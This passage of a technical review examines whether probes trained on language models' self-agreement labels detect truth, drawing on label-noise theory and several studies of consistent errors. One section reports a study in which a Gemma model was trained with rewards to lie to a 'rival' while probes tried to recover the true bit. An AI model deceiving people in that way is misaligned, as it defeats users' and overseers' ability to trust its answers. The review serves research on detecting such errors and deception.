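The term v(h) accounts for consistent errors. If every wrong answer varied between samples and every correct answer stayed the same, v would be 0, u would be 1, and the two probabilities would be equal.

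### Label errors that depend only on truth

Suppose u and v are the same for every hidden state. The chance of a mistaken label may then differ between correct and wrong answers, but it doesn't depend on the topic, the wording or anything else in h. This is called class-dependent label noise. The formula becomes a straight line with slope u − v, and the line rises as long as correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to get the label "true".

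With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, for example, hidden states with a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of a correct answer have a 42%, 60% and 78% chance of the label "true". The order is unchanged, even though 30% of wrong answers have the wrong label. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and others with showing that optimizing AUROC on such labels gives the same solution as optimizing it on clean labels. A probe trained on agreement labels would then rank hidden states by their chance of a correct answer, despite the noisy labels.

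The probe's outputs would still be poor estimates of correctness. They would all lie between 0.3 and 0.9, so an answer that was certainly wrong would get 0.3. This worsens the Brier score but does not affect AUROC.

The result also assumes that the probe can represent P(Z=1 | h), which limits how well it applies in practice. If P(T=1 | h) has exactly the form σ(w·h + b), the probability of the label "true" is a squashed version of that curve, which logistic regression can't match exactly. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, found that minimizing the number of classification errors is robust to many kinds of label noise, but minimizing most other losses is not. Menon and colleagues cite a result that, in the worst case, linear classifiers trained with common convex losses can perform little better than random guessing even when every label has the same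 chance of being flipped.

### A hidden state that adds nothing to the label

The rankings also agree under a quite different condition. Suppose that once Z is known, h gives no further information about whether the answer is correct. Let t₁ be the share of answers labeled "true" that are correct, and t₀ the share of answers labeled "false" that are correct. Then

P(T=1 | h) = t₀ + (t₁ − t₀) · P(Z=1 | h).

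This is again a rising straight line if t₁ is greater than t₀. The agreement-trained probe therefore ranks answers as well as any probe could, but only because the hidden state contains no truth signal apart from agreement. Among answers with the same label, every probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, and training on known correct answers wouldn't help. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that some earlier theory on learning from automatic labels makes this same assumption, and that under it there is nothing to gain from training a classifier. For agreement labels, the probe's only benefit would be avoiding the computation needed for sampling.

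If an agreement-trained probe and a correctness-trained probe get similar scores, as they did on familiar questions in Kossen and colleagues' tests, either condition could be the reason. Looking only at answers the model always repeats can distinguish the two conditions. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) did this with questions about company filings. Among unanimous answers, correctness-trained probes distinguished right from wrong with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.77, depending on the model and dataset. The hidden states therefore contained information about truth beyond the agreement label, though a probe trained on agreement wouldn't necessarily find it.

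The amount of extra information probably varies between tasks. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, a probe trained on correctness still gave that answer a score of about 0.67.

### When the labels fit both interpretations

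If a training set contained only confident correct answers and unsure wrong ones, truth (T) and agreement (Z) would have the same value on every example, and we could not tell from the labels which of the two the probe had learned.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem, which it calls perfect aliasing, in a simple game. A model sees a secret bit and has to report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer always match, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. At the final layer of a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards to deceive rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backward, as a probe for the required answer would. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, although they also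 had about twice as many examples.

The identical labels did not always lead to this result. In two other models, which gave rivals a constant answer, the probe trained on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. A probe's behavior outside its training conditions can therefore depend on details of the hidden states that its labels don't determine.

Jayabahu's remedy was to add examples on which the two candidate labels differ and give them the correct label. This isn't possible with agreement labels. T and Z do differ on consistent errors, but agreement labels mark those errors "true", so adding them to the training set favors agreement over truth.

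### Why consistent errors are not class-dependent noise

Under class-dependent noise, every wrong answer has the same chance of being labelled "true", whatever its hidden state. Consistent errors are unlikely to fit this assumption. If a misconception is common in the training data, a model may repeat it in every answer on the subject. If a model ignores minus signs when a question asks how much revenue "declined", it will make that mistake for many companies. Hidden states represent topic and phrasing, so a probe can learn which topics and phrasings produce high agreement, even if the model's accuracy on them is low.

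In a hypothetical example, a probe can tell apart two topics, school geography and popular medical myths. The model answers 80% of the geography questions correctly and 40% of the medical ones. For both, 90% of correct answers get the label "true". But the model's mistakes in geography are mostly guesses, so only 20% of them are labeled "true", compared with 80% of its mistakes about medical myths. The chance of the label "true" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for geography and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.84 for the myths. A probe that uses only the topic and fits its labels perfectly will rank the medical answers above the geography answers, although they are half as likely to be correct. Training on more data labeled this way would produce the same wrong ranking more consistently.

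Two existing results suggest that actual agreement labels depart from class-dependent noise in this way. Under such noise, if a score has an AUROC of A for truth, its AUROC for predicting the agreement label is

0.5 + (t₁ − t₀)(A − 0.5).

Since t₁ − t₀ is at most 1, any score that does better than chance should predict truth at least as well as it predicts agreement. But Kossen and colleagues generally found that hidden states predicted semantic entropy better than they predicted accuracy. Mistakes in the answer keys or too little training data for the correctness-trained probes could explain some of this. If they don't explain all of it, the hidden states must contain information about agreement that is unrelated to truth.

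If label errors depended only on truth, a probe's AUROC for truth should be the same among confident answers, among unsure answers and over all answers. Wang tested three models on two datasets, and in all six cases the correctness-trained probe had a lower AUROC within each group than overall. The differences ranged from 0.02 to 0.19. Most were modest, and some of the groups were small.

### Noise that depends on the hidden state

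Label noise is instance-dependent when the chance of an error varies with the input. Menon and colleagues prove that if correct and wrong answers with the same hidden state are equally likely to be mislabeled, and this chance is always below one half, then P(Z=1 | h) is above one half exactly where P(T=1 | h) is. Under these conditions, a probe could still sort answers into probably right and probably wrong.

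The ranking can change, though. Suppose one group of answers is 90% correct and has 40% of its labels flipped, while another is 70% correct and has 10% flipped. An answer then has a 58% chance of being labeled "true" in the first group and a 66% chance in the second. Both chances are correctly above one half, but the group with more correct answers is ranked lower.

Menon and colleagues also identify a kind of instance-dependent noise that preserves the ranking. Roughly, label errors must become rarer as the truth gets easier to predict from the input. This condition is plausible for human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases, but less plausible for agreement labels. An answer repeating a well-known myth might be easy to recognize as false from the hidden state and still be labeled "true" nearly every time.

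How much damage such errors do depends on how often they outvote the correct labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compare the best guess under the noisy labels with the best guess under the true ones. For a yes-or-no question, their measure of usable signal at h is

[P(Z=1 | h) − ½] / [P(T=1 | h) − ½],

or zero if this is negative. In the medical example, the numerator is 0.34 and the denominator −0.10, so the usable signal is zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a share ε of the inputs has little or no usable signal, no learning method that sees only noisy labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the optimum. This remains true with unlimited data, unless there is some further assumption about how the noisy labels relate to the true ones.

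Lang and colleagues argue that when one model labels data for another, its errors shouldn't be treated as random noise, because the labeling model gives certain inputs the wrong label every time. Agreement labels contain both systematic and random errors, since sampling can give the same question different labels in different runs.

### When a probe can beat its labels

A probe can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. If 20% of the labels in a group of similar answers are wrong at random, a simple probe can't reproduce each mistake, so it learns the majority label for the group. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) describes research on why this works in neural networks. Updates from random label errors tend to cancel out, while updates from correct labels add up. Whether a network eventually learns the errors depends on whether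 they are consistently related to the input.

The improvement can be large. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a fixed image model, much as a probe learns from the hidden states of a fixed language model. In their noisiest ten-category dataset, human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the images, but the classifier still labeled 95.7% of the test images correctly. Zhu and colleagues estimate that annotators were more likely to choose a particular wrong category than the right one for at most about 4% of the images.

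This result comes from a setting that tolerates more label errors than a truthfulness probe's does. With ten categories, the correct label can be the most common one even if more than half of the labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over nine alternatives. With only "true" and "false", every error falls on the same alternative, so the wrong label becomes the most common one once errors exceed one half.

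Experiments on language models can also overstate how well probes tolerate wrong labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 classification tasks and mislabeled up to half of the training examples, chosen at random. Such tests measure how well a probe copes with sampling noise, but give little indication of how it copes with a model that is wrong about an entire subject.

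By averaging out sampling noise, a probe can measure the model's confidence more accurately than the agreement labels do, but this is different from detecting truth. Suppose a question happens to get ten identical answers even though the model's answer distribution is varied. The probe may correctly give it a low score because similar questions have low agreement. This will often help the probe detect mistakes too, because the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

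A probe will learn a consistent error in its labels unless something prevents it from fitting them. Lang and colleagues show that a trained model corrects its labels' mistakes when it can't fit them without making additional errors elsewhere, which happens when mislabeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors. In one of their examples, reviews containing "incredible" are labeled positive and those containing "horrible" are labeled negative. A classifier that takes individual words as input can reproduce this rule perfectly, including its mistakes. A linear probe on a representation of the whole text does better than the rule because the representation places a review that uses "incredible" sarcastically closer to other negative reviews.

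A probe could correct a consistent error in the same way if the error's hidden state resembled those of wrong answers the model is unsure about. This is the best theoretical case for agreement-trained probes finding truth. If hidden states have a feature that marks false answers whether or not the model is confident, the probe can learn to use it from the wrong answers the model is unsure about.

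A feature for agreement fits the labels better than a feature for truth. Suppose h contained one feature equal to T and another equal to Z. A probe using Z would have almost zero loss, while a probe using T would mispredict every mistaken label, so training would produce a probe that uses agreement. If h contained only a rough measure of agreement, the truth feature would help predict the labels, and the probe would use both. How much truth such a probe learns therefore depends partly on how badly the hidden state represents confidence.

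*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a wide network trained on a narrower network's labels. In some settings, the wide network's error scales with the square of the narrow network's error, so halving the narrow network's error would cut the wide network's to about a quarter. In others, the wide network does not improve on the narrow one. The narrow network's mistakes come from its limited size, so they differ from a misconception that a language model learns from text.

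An experiment by Xi and colleagues shows that a model can learn the errors in agreement labels. They trained a model to state, as its confidence, the share of sampled answers that matched its own answer. On 13.4% of questions, this share was far below the estimate of a probe trained on correctness. The share underestimated accuracy on those questions by 0.38, while the probe's estimate was close to the actual accuracy. The trained model reproduced the underestimate. Agreement was too low in these cases rather than too high, but the error was regular enough for the model to learn.

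### A worked example with three models

Wang counts an answer as confident if all eight additional samples match it. The shares of the four kinds of answer on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, let us calculate how good the agreement labels are. All rows except the four shares and the measured AUROC are calculated from the rounded shares.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
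|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 64% | 30% | 58% |
| Confident and wrong | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Unsure and correct | 6% | 30% | 10% |
| Unsure and wrong | 11% | 35% | 18% |
| Labels that match the truth | 75% | 65% | 76% |
| "True" labels that are right | 77% | 86% | 81% |
| AUROC of the two-valued label | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Measured AUROC of graded agreement | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Highest possible AUROC of graded agreement | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

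For Qwen3-8B, the labels match the truth for the 64% of answers that are confident and correct and the 11% that are unsure and wrong, which is 75% in total. Labeling every answer "true" would be right for 70%, so agreement adds only five points. Of the 83% of answers labeled "true", 77% are correct (64/83).

AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. If a probe reproduced these labels perfectly, the correct answer would score higher when it was labeled confident and the wrong one unsure, which happens in 64/70 × 11/30, or 33.5%, of pairs. The reverse happens in 6/70 × 19/30, or 5.4%. The other 61.1% are ties, so the probe's AUROC would be 0.335 + 0.611/2 = 0.64.

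The same AUROC follows from u and v, as 0.5 + (u − v)/2. Across all of Qwen3-8B's answers, 91% of the correct ones (u) and 63% of the wrong ones (v) get the label "true", which gives 0.64. Menon and colleagues' guarantee for instance-dependent noise can't apply when v is 63%, because it requires fewer than half of the labels to be mistaken at every hidden state.

Llama-3.1-8B's labels are less accurate overall than Qwen3-8B's, at 65%, but its "true" labels are more reliable, at 86%. It rarely repeats a wrong answer eight times, but its answers also vary on half of the questions it gets right. Its label has an AUROC of 0.69, higher than Qwen3-8B's.

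A graded score can do better than a two-valued label because it distinguishes an answer that seven of eight samples match from one that none match. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of matching samples has an AUROC of 0.82. For Qwen3-8B, it reaches only 0.65 because all the confident answers are tied at the top. Even if graded agreement ranked every unsure correct answer above every unsure wrong one, these ties would limit the AUROC to about 0.66.

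An agreement-trained probe isn't bound by that limit, because its output varies among answers with the same label. If label errors depended only on truth, the probe would rank the confident answers as well as the hidden state allows. If the hidden state contained no information about truth beyond the label, their ranking would be unrelated to truth. If consistent errors cluster in subjects where the model is especially confident, the probe could rank some of these errors above the correct answers.

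## How often models are consistent and wrong

The more common consistent errors are, the more they distort agreement labels. Estimates in studies from 2025 and 2026 range from about 5% of all answers to 99% of the hallucinated answers on one dataset. Some of this variation comes from differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from how each study samples, compares and grades answers.

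### Model size

Tan and colleagues use the strictest definition of a consistent error, which requires 15 samples to match the wrong answer given at temperature zero. They draw the samples at temperature 0.5 and check every pair of the 16 answers with a model trained to judge entailment. All other errors count as inconsistent.

They counted both kinds of error for nine models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Five were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four were Llama 3.1 or 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more.

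Consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of what larger models get wrong. This doesn't necessarily make "true" labels less reliable, because larger models also repeat more correct answers. Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 40 of them unanimously, and repeats 10 of its 40 wrong answers. Of its 50 "true" labels, 80% are right. A larger model gets 80 right, 70 of them unanimously, and repeats 10 of its 20 wrong answers. Its "true" labels are right 87.5% of the time. But half of its wrong answers are labeled "true", compared with a quarter of the small model's, so the probe trains on fewer correctly labeled wrong answers.

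*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a related pattern in long answers, which contain many claims. It measured semantic entropy on claims for which a web search found no support. Where a run of such claims began, the average entropy was 0.365 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.255 for Qwen3-8B. For unsupported claims that directly followed another one, it was 0.264 and 0.167, respectively. Entropy generally fell with model size, although the 4B model's was slightly higher than the 1.7B model's. These averages don't count consistent errors, but they also suggest that larger models agree with themselves more when they are wrong.

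The larger models were more accurate overall, although the title could suggest otherwise. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the 0.6B model to 75% for the 32B model. But accuracy fell more from the start of a response to its end in larger models. Unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim were nearly four times as common as those that began a run, and their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. This is probably because the model builds on a falsehood already in its text. If so, agreement labels for individual claims would be least reliable after the first error in a response.

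### Reasoning on and off

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing them with other models reveals little about the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, therefore tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode, at temperature 0.6. This test supplied half of the study's 74,944 samples, and four other models supplied the rest.

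The study measures how likely two wrong answers to the same question are to coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

C = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, and four of them give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six gave 12, it would be 1.

The average index was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.035 and 0.431. If reasoning had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two models. Four of the ten confidence intervals also include zero, so the evidence is the uniform direction of the differences rather than any single difference.

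Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the two modes get different questions wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was higher with reasoning on in nine combinations, and the tenth had too few such questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open answers, reasoning also reduced Qwen3-8B's distinct answers from 522 to 339. On multiple-choice questions, both modes used all the available options, but the wrong answers were more concentrated on one option with reasoning on.

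This doesn't mean that reasoning creates more repeated errors in total. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns are calculated from the others by multiplying the average index by the number of questions it covers.

| | Collision index, on | Collision index, off | Questions with two or more errors, on | Questions with two or more errors, off | Product, on | Product, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
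| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 25 | 117 | 13 | 44 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 28 | 79 | 7 | 11 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 13 | 39 | 3 | 9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 100 | 135 | 77 | 88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 65 | 100 | 49 | 60 |

The product is lower with reasoning on in every row. With reasoning, a wrong answer is more likely to recur, but models get so many fewer questions wrong that the total repetition of wrong answers falls. The reduction is large on mathematics and small on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

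Althoubi reaches a similar conclusion about majority voting. Voting can go wrong mainly on questions where fewer than half of the samples are correct, and reasoning reduced the share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the ten combinations. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the study's four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for its four other models. But the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with, and the extra samples eliminated about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

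With reasoning on, a model's agreement labels would contain fewer repeated errors, but agreement would be slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks together. The declines for Qwen3-32B were similar or smaller.

### Post-training

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes models more confident in both right and wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability (geometric mean) of at least 0.95. Each base model gave 38 to 104 such answers. The post-trained versions each gave 560 to 2,061, which is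 10 to 35 times as many.

Confident correct answers also became more common, but by less. Based on the same counts, accuracy among answers above the 0.95 threshold was 96% to 97% for the base models and 74% to 89% for the post-trained ones.

High probability is not the same as self-agreement, so Huang and colleagues also drew ten new answers to each of these questions at temperature 0.7. They report that 68.4% of the confident errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. The correct answer appeared in only about 7% and 6% of cases, respectively. The paper sometimes describes persistence as a share of errors and sometimes as a share of generated answers, which can give very different figures. If a model repeated every error in exactly seven of ten samples, 70% of the generated answers would match the original error, but no error would appear in all ten.

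The exact counts are also uncertain. Post-trained Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one set of results and 924 in another, and the paper's tables conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. In both sets, the assistants made at least ten times as many confident errors as the base models when given their usual chat prompts. Part of this increase came from the prompt format, but three of the assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when Huang and colleagues gave them prompts without the chat format.

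Confident errors increased at each training stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B. The base model made 63. That number rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase from training on pairs to its objective, which always rewards a larger gap in probability between the better and the worse answer, even when the model has no information about the fact in question. When they capped the gap, confident errors in a version of Mistral-7B fell by up to 35% compared with the standard objective.

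These results fit Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are better calibrated than assistants, and suggest that base models might provide better agreement labels. A researcher could train a probe for the assistant on the base model's questions, answers and labels, since the PINOSE experiments showed that labels can transfer between models. None of these studies tests this.

### The share of errors that are consistent

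Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured what share of all errors came with high agreement. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions from three sets of professional finance exams and from FinQA. Despite the paper's title, the models did not judge other models' answers.

Most of the test involved changing the question rather than resampling the answer. For each kind of change, such as rewording the question, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, the researchers compared the original answer with the answers to three altered versions. They computed a consistency score from the entropy of the answers, with 1 meaning that all were identical, and treated 0.8 or more as high. The 23,170 results divide as follows:

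| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High consistency** | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| **Low consistency** | 1,577 | 801 |

High-consistency errors made up 5.2% of all results and 60% of the errors. Across datasets, their share of the errors ranged from 48% on the easiest exam to 83% on FinQA. Wang's counts for three smaller models on FinQA imply shares between about an eighth and just under two thirds.

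Raising the threshold makes little difference. Even when only results with a perfect score counted as consistent, 5.05% of all results were consistent errors. If a perfect score means identical answers, the 5.05% implies that about 96% of the high-consistency errors had the same answer in all altered versions, but the paper reports only 77.7%. By either figure, most of these errors were the same wrong answer repeated.

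Another way to count consistent errors is to find questions whose sampled answers all fall into one meaning group, giving them zero semantic entropy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on seven datasets, usually with ten samples at temperature 1. Among questions with a hallucinated answer, the share with only one meaning group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial news.

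The 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a vector and grouped answers with similar vectors. Two summaries that differ in a single figure or company name would have very similar vectors, and these are the kinds of mistakes the dataset was designed to provoke. Ten summaries could therefore contain ten different mistakes and still form one group. With GPT-5.4, a measure that used the exact degree of similarity between the summaries detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.750, while semantic entropy scored 0.492. At least for that model, the grouping discarded informative differences between the summaries.

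If the grouping method can't detect the differences between summaries, a hallucinated summary gets the label "true" in the probe's training data whether or not the model repeated its mistake. A finer grouping method could correct some of these labels, but not the labels for errors the model actually makes consistently.

### Why the counts can't be compared

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the count:

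| | Answers compared | Temperature | When two answers match | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 15 samples and the temperature-zero answer | 0.5 | Each entails the other | All errors |
| Althoubi | 8 samples | 0.6 | Same number or option | Pairs of wrong answers to one question |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 samples | 0.7 | Same name or entity | Errors with probability of at least 0.95 |
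| Zhang and colleagues | The original answer and 3 answers to altered questions | Not the source of variation in most tests | Same answer | All errors |
| Pawar and colleagues | Usually 10 samples | 1.0 | Similar vectors | Hallucinated answers |

Temperature has a particularly large effect. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1, the persistence of confident errors fell from 82.6% to 44.1% in Mistral-7B and from 86.8% to 49.5% in Qwen3-8B. The change added no knowledge to the models, and most of the new answers were also wrong.

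Taking more samples also makes a unanimous wrong answer less likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 95%, three samples all give it 86% of the time, eight samples 66% and fifteen samples 46%. A lower temperature can outweigh this effect. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 90% at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 10%. Ten samples at temperature 1, as in Pawar and colleagues' experiments, all give the wrong answer about 35% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and all 15 samples in Tan and colleagues' test give it about 83% of the time.

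The labels for PINOSE and the semantic entropy probes, which come from samples at temperature 1, should therefore contain fewer unanimous errors than a count at temperature 0.5 suggests, although correct answers also vary more at the higher temperature. Neither method requires unanimity for its "true" class, so both classes also include some errors that Tan and colleagues would call inconsistent.

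The test for whether answers match can raise or lower the count of consistent errors. Vector similarity can merge answers that differ in one important detail, which makes errors look more consistent than they are. With entailment, sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and wrongly classifying one pair as not matching is enough to make a consistent error look inconsistent. This is unlikely when the answers are identical short phrases, but more likely when they are differently worded sentences.

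How often wrong answers match also depends on the question's format. Two random wrong guesses match a third of the time on a question with four options, but would hardly ever match on an open mathematics problem. The higher collision index for Qwen3-8B without reasoning on GPQA-Diamond (0.65) than on MATH-500 (0.38) therefore doesn't show that the model has firmer false beliefs about science than about mathematics.

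Grading mistakes tend to inflate the count of consistent errors, because a correct answer that the model always repeats is counted as one if the answer key is wrong or lacks an alternative name. In the finance experiment, if 1% of the correct high-consistency answers had been marked wrong, about 200 of the 1,213 apparent consistent errors would be grading mistakes. Tan and colleagues used a language model as the grader, and it disagreed with human judgment on one of 300 answers. Huang and colleagues had two people check 500 confident errors, and 493 were genuine. These checks suggest that grading mistakes explain only a small part of those two studies' results.

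### Where agreement is still a good guide

Agreement predicts correctness best on free-response mathematics problems, which usually have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. For the two Qwen3 models, its AUROC on MATH-500 was between 0.918 and 0.956, with or without reasoning. Althoubi also found that when most of a model's samples were correct, majority voting almost never chose a wrong answer.

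Agreement predicts correctness less well on multiple-choice questions, partly because of lucky guesses. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Suppose it can reliably answer some questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest. Then it can reliably answer only 18% of them, and more than half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so under this assumption no measure of its confidence could have an AUROC above 0.735. The AUROC of agreement was 0.605.

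A bias toward certain positions in the list of options can also make a model's samples agree without reflecting knowledge. Althoubi cites an audit in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond when more than 80% of its samples agreed. In the same audit, shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

Agreement also predicted correctness poorly in Pawar and colleagues' experiments. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.481 and 0.624 on the seven datasets, well below the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for earlier models. The coarse grouping may explain some of the difference.

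The finance results show why the quality of the labels depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how often it repeats errors. High-consistency answers were correct more often than low-consistency ones (94% versus 66%). But labeling high-consistency answers "true" and low-consistency answers "false" would match the truth 88% of the time, whereas labeling every answer "true" would be right 91% of the time. This is because two thirds of the "false" labels would be attached to correct answers. A probe trained on these labels would have 1,577 correct answers and 801 wrong ones as its examples of falsehood, and the other 1,213 wrong answers would be among its examples of truth.

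## Detecting errors among answers the model always repeats

A test restricted to answers that the model repeats in every sample removes agreement as a clue. A detector that measures only agreement has an AUROC of 0.5 on such a test. If a probe still ranks correct answers above wrong ones, the hidden states must contain some other useful information.

A probe that detects errors among unanimous answers may be picking up the model's confidence rather than truth. Unanimous answers can still differ in confidence, because a handful of samples measures it only roughly. An answer with a probability of 90% appears in all eight samples 43% of the time, and one with a probability of 99.9% does so 99% of the time. A probe could rank the second above the first just by measuring confidence more precisely than the samples do, so its score means little without a comparison to good measures of confidence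 taken from the model's output.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on four models, using questions from SciQ and TriviaQA. For each model and dataset, they built one test set whose wrong answers were all consistent errors and another with the same number of wrong answers, all inconsistent errors. The correctness-trained probe was a small neural network that used the hidden state of the answer's last token. The averages below are over the eight pairings of model and dataset.

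| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, inconsistent errors | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, consistent errors | Average, inconsistent errors | Average, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

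Semantic entropy scored below 0.5 in six of the eight tests, probably because of how Tan and colleagues chose the answers. They required the wrong answers to be unanimous but describe no such requirement for the correct ones. If all the wrong answers and a share *c* of the correct ones are unanimous, a detector that treats unanimous answers as correct ties on a share *c* of the pairs and ranks the rest backward. Its AUROC is then *c*/2, or 0.45 when *c* is 0.9.

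A probe trained on correctness could use the same imbalance by treating very high agreement as a sign of error. But semantic entropy with its ranking reversed would average only 0.54, so most of the probe's margin must come from something else.

The probe's average still fell by about 0.10 from inconsistent to consistent errors. Tan and colleagues conclude that consistent errors are harder to distinguish from correct answers even in the hidden states, so they suggest adding a second model's hidden states. But at least part of the fall may simply be due to the loss of confidence as a clue. Confidence is excellent for detecting inconsistent errors, where semantic entropy scored 0.88, and a probe can use it there, but it doesn't help with consistent errors. Any signal of truth in the hidden states could be equally strong in both sets.

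### Unanimous answers about company filings

The FinQA study by Wang is a cleaner test because it holds correct and wrong answers to the same standard. It used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and added a second dataset, TAT-QA, whose questions about annual reports are shorter. The procedure was:

1. The model reads an excerpt from a filing, reasons step by step and gives one number. It always chooses the most likely token.
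2. A program compares the number with the known answer. It allows a difference of 2% and certain differences of scale, such as 0.12 for 12%.
3. The model answers eight more times at temperature 0.7. The first answer counts as confident only if all eight match it under the same rules.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict correctness from the average hidden state over the tokens of the first answer. Wang fixed the layer in advance, two thirds of the way through the model.

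Wang divided the questions into five groups, or folds, and scored each fold with a probe trained on the other four. All questions about one document went into the same fold. A random split let the probe train and test on questions about the same documents, which raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

The probe competed with four output signals: three scores based on token probabilities, and the model's self-judgement. It also competed with a classifier that combined all four and trained on the same correctness labels. A further probe used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Among unanimous answers, the results were:

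| AUROC | Unanimous answers (wrong) | Best single output signal | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 2,503 (1,137) | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,085 (329) | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 2,141 (861) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 459 (74) | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
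| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 307 (44) | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 434 (72) | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

On FinQA, the probe beat the best single output signal by 0.13 to 0.15, and all three confidence intervals exclude zero. It beat the combination by 0.11 to 0.16. On TAT-QA, it beat the best single signal by only 0.06 to 0.12, and two of the three intervals include zero. TAT-QA had only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model to detect, so this result is suggestive at best.

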